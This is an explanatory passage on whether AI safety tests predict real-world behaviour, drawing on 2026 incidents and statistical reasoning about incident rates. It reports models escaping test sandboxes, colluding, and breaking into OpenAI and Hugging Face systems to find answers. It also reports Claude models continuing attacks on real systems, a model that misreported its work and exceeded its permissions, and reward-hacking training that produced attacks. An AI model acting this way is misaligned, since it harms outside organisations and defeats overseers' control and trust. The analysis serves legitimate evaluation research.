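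OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This would be some evidence of trial-level surrogacy, but OpenAI gives no figures. As with calculator hacking, it also had to discover the failures before it could measure them.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But the test was easy to do well on because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such failures. The model also does not repeat the same bad action every time, so some replays may have gone well by chance.

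OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed, but did not say how many sessions took place in that time. By the rule of three, 300 sessions without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and 30,000 with a rate of up to 0.01%.

### Tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software weakness to find a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block risky hacking in its products because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability (OpenAI, 2026). It considered the test environment highly isolated because the models could use the network only to install software through an internal service.

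The models found flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They also communicated with one another, although they were supposed to work separately. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

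The incident supports the capability tests, since OpenAI concluded that the hacking abilities it had seen in tests also apply to real systems. But the prediction that the models' actions would stay inside the test environment was wrong.

The incident is a poor guide to how often OpenAI's products would do the same. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A forecast for the product based on tests without that software and those instructions could therefore be 100 times too high, and a forecast for OpenAI's own research environment based on tests of the product could be 100 times too low. The figure comes from a test, so the difference in real use may be larger or smaller.

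The tasks also encouraged the behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some models carried on after they had the answer, on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had found it. Ordinary users sometimes set impossible tasks too, but probably much less often than a test that measures the limits of a model's ability.

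Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI acknowledges that one team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The company monitored models' reasoning in much of its training and internal coding, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to recognise this kind of behaviour.

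METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Readers have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

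In these runs, the models correctly recognised that they were in a test, which made harmful actions seem harmless. Researchers usually worry instead that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The models differed in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real.

| Model | Runs | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the target was real, but continued |
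| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The internal model was the newest of the three. Anthropic says the evidence is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Each model worked on a different scenario, and all four Opus 4.7 runs used the same one, so those four runs provide less evidence than runs on four different scenarios would.

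Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted evidence of a real connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The second was a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also mentions that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so misconfiguration cannot explain that case.

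An incident report alone cannot separate these causes, because they were all present at once. Anthropic is therefore rerunning the models with specific changes to the environment. It has also tested one possible cause by training a model on 80 tasks with flaws that let the model cheat. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model attacked simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

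### A release that the tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of results from the company's own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that balancing this persistence against staying within set limits remains difficult.

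The result reversed an improvement that OpenAI had reported in the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which it said was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a developer with only one result could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other situation.

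The public never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody can observe whether its tests predicted its behaviour correctly. Schultzberg describes this missing-outcome problem, but here the outcomes are missing for a model that failed its tests. The public record would look the same whether the tests were right and OpenAI prevented harm, or they exaggerated the problem, as OpenAI's test of respecting warnings did, and the company withheld a useful model unnecessarily.

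Later events also do not show whether the tests were right about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but that model's behaviour cannot show how GPT-6.1 Astra would have behaved. On 20 September, an OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training, but according to Mint it was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident does not confirm the test results. OpenAI could learn more by letting a few staff use the shelved model under close monitoring, although they would probably use it differently from the public.

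Extra safeguards can also make it hard to tell from later events whether a pre-deployment test was right. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the models may have been less helpful than the companies feared, or nobody may have tried.

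### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports mostly describe one of the four possible combinations of test result and later behaviour.

| Test result | The model would behave well in use | The model would behave badly in use |
|---|---|---|
| No problem found, so the developer releases the model | Usually goes unreported | Becomes an incident report if someone notices |
| Problem found, so the developer withholds the model | Nobody can observe this | Nobody can observe this |

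Readers cannot calculate how often a clean test result is wrong from incident reports alone, because they also need the number of clean results that were followed by good behaviour. Suppose a reader knows of five releases that went badly after clean tests. If developers released ten systems with clean tests in total, clean results were wrong half the time, but if they released 1,000, clean results were wrong 0.5% of the time.

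OpenAI reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If the sycophantic update was one of these and the other four had no serious faults, one in five failed, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.5% to 72%. The other four might have had faults that nobody noticed.

Whether an incident is recorded depends on who looks for it. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not detected the intrusions. Without the review, Anthropic's public record would have looked better, even though its models had behaved the same way. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly may therefore report more incidents than a less careful competitor.

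### Exposure and comparable conditions

Automated driving has the same problem, although its public records are more systematic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines why those records are a poor basis for comparing companies. The paper is an argument about measurement and doesn't rank driving systems.

California required companies that tested automated cars to report the miles driven and the number of *disengagements*, occasions when the automated system stops driving. But companies chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so one that tested in a crowded city centre could have more disengagements per mile than one that tested on quiet roads, even if its system was safer. The state says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

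A federal programme collects crash reports. Some reports are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and the counts do not account for *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a crash to occur. Suppose one company reports 20 crashes and another reports five. If the first company's cars drove 10 million miles and the second's drove one million, the first company had the lower crash rate, with two crashes per million miles compared with five.

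Lin and colleagues regard studies that adjust for distance as stronger evidence. One such study compared Waymo's cars, over 7.14 million miles without a human driver, with estimates for human drivers. The comparison is valid only if the human figures come from similar roads and conditions. The distance is also too short to measure very rare events. If a type of severe crash happens once in 100 million miles, there is a 93% chance that none will occur in 7.14 million. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate differences in such outcomes.

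One proposal is that anyone who uses operational data to compare systems first write an *evaluation contract*. It would state the capability being compared, the outcome counted, the amount of exposure, the operating conditions, how the data were produced, and what the systems are being compared with.

Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. The total number of runs is not enough to interpret this rate. Anthropic says that Claude could have obtained internet access in all of them, but in many it may never have come across a real outside system. If it did so in only 1,000 runs, for example, the rate among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times as high. Neither rate would predict what Anthropic's customers will see, because the runs were hacking exercises without the safeguards of the released models, which Anthropic says would have blocked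 the behaviour. The review also does not show whether Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's account of its incident gives no comparable rate.

The retailer can collect better data on its own assistant. Suppose it receives 20 complaints about misleading replies from 100,000 conversations in November and 40 from 400,000 in December. Complaints have doubled, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per 100,000 conversations. The assistant may have improved, or a larger share of December's questions may have been simple ones about deliveries, so the retailer should compare the rates for each kind of question. Staff should also check a random sample of conversations that led to no complaint, because some customers may never have found out that a reply was false.
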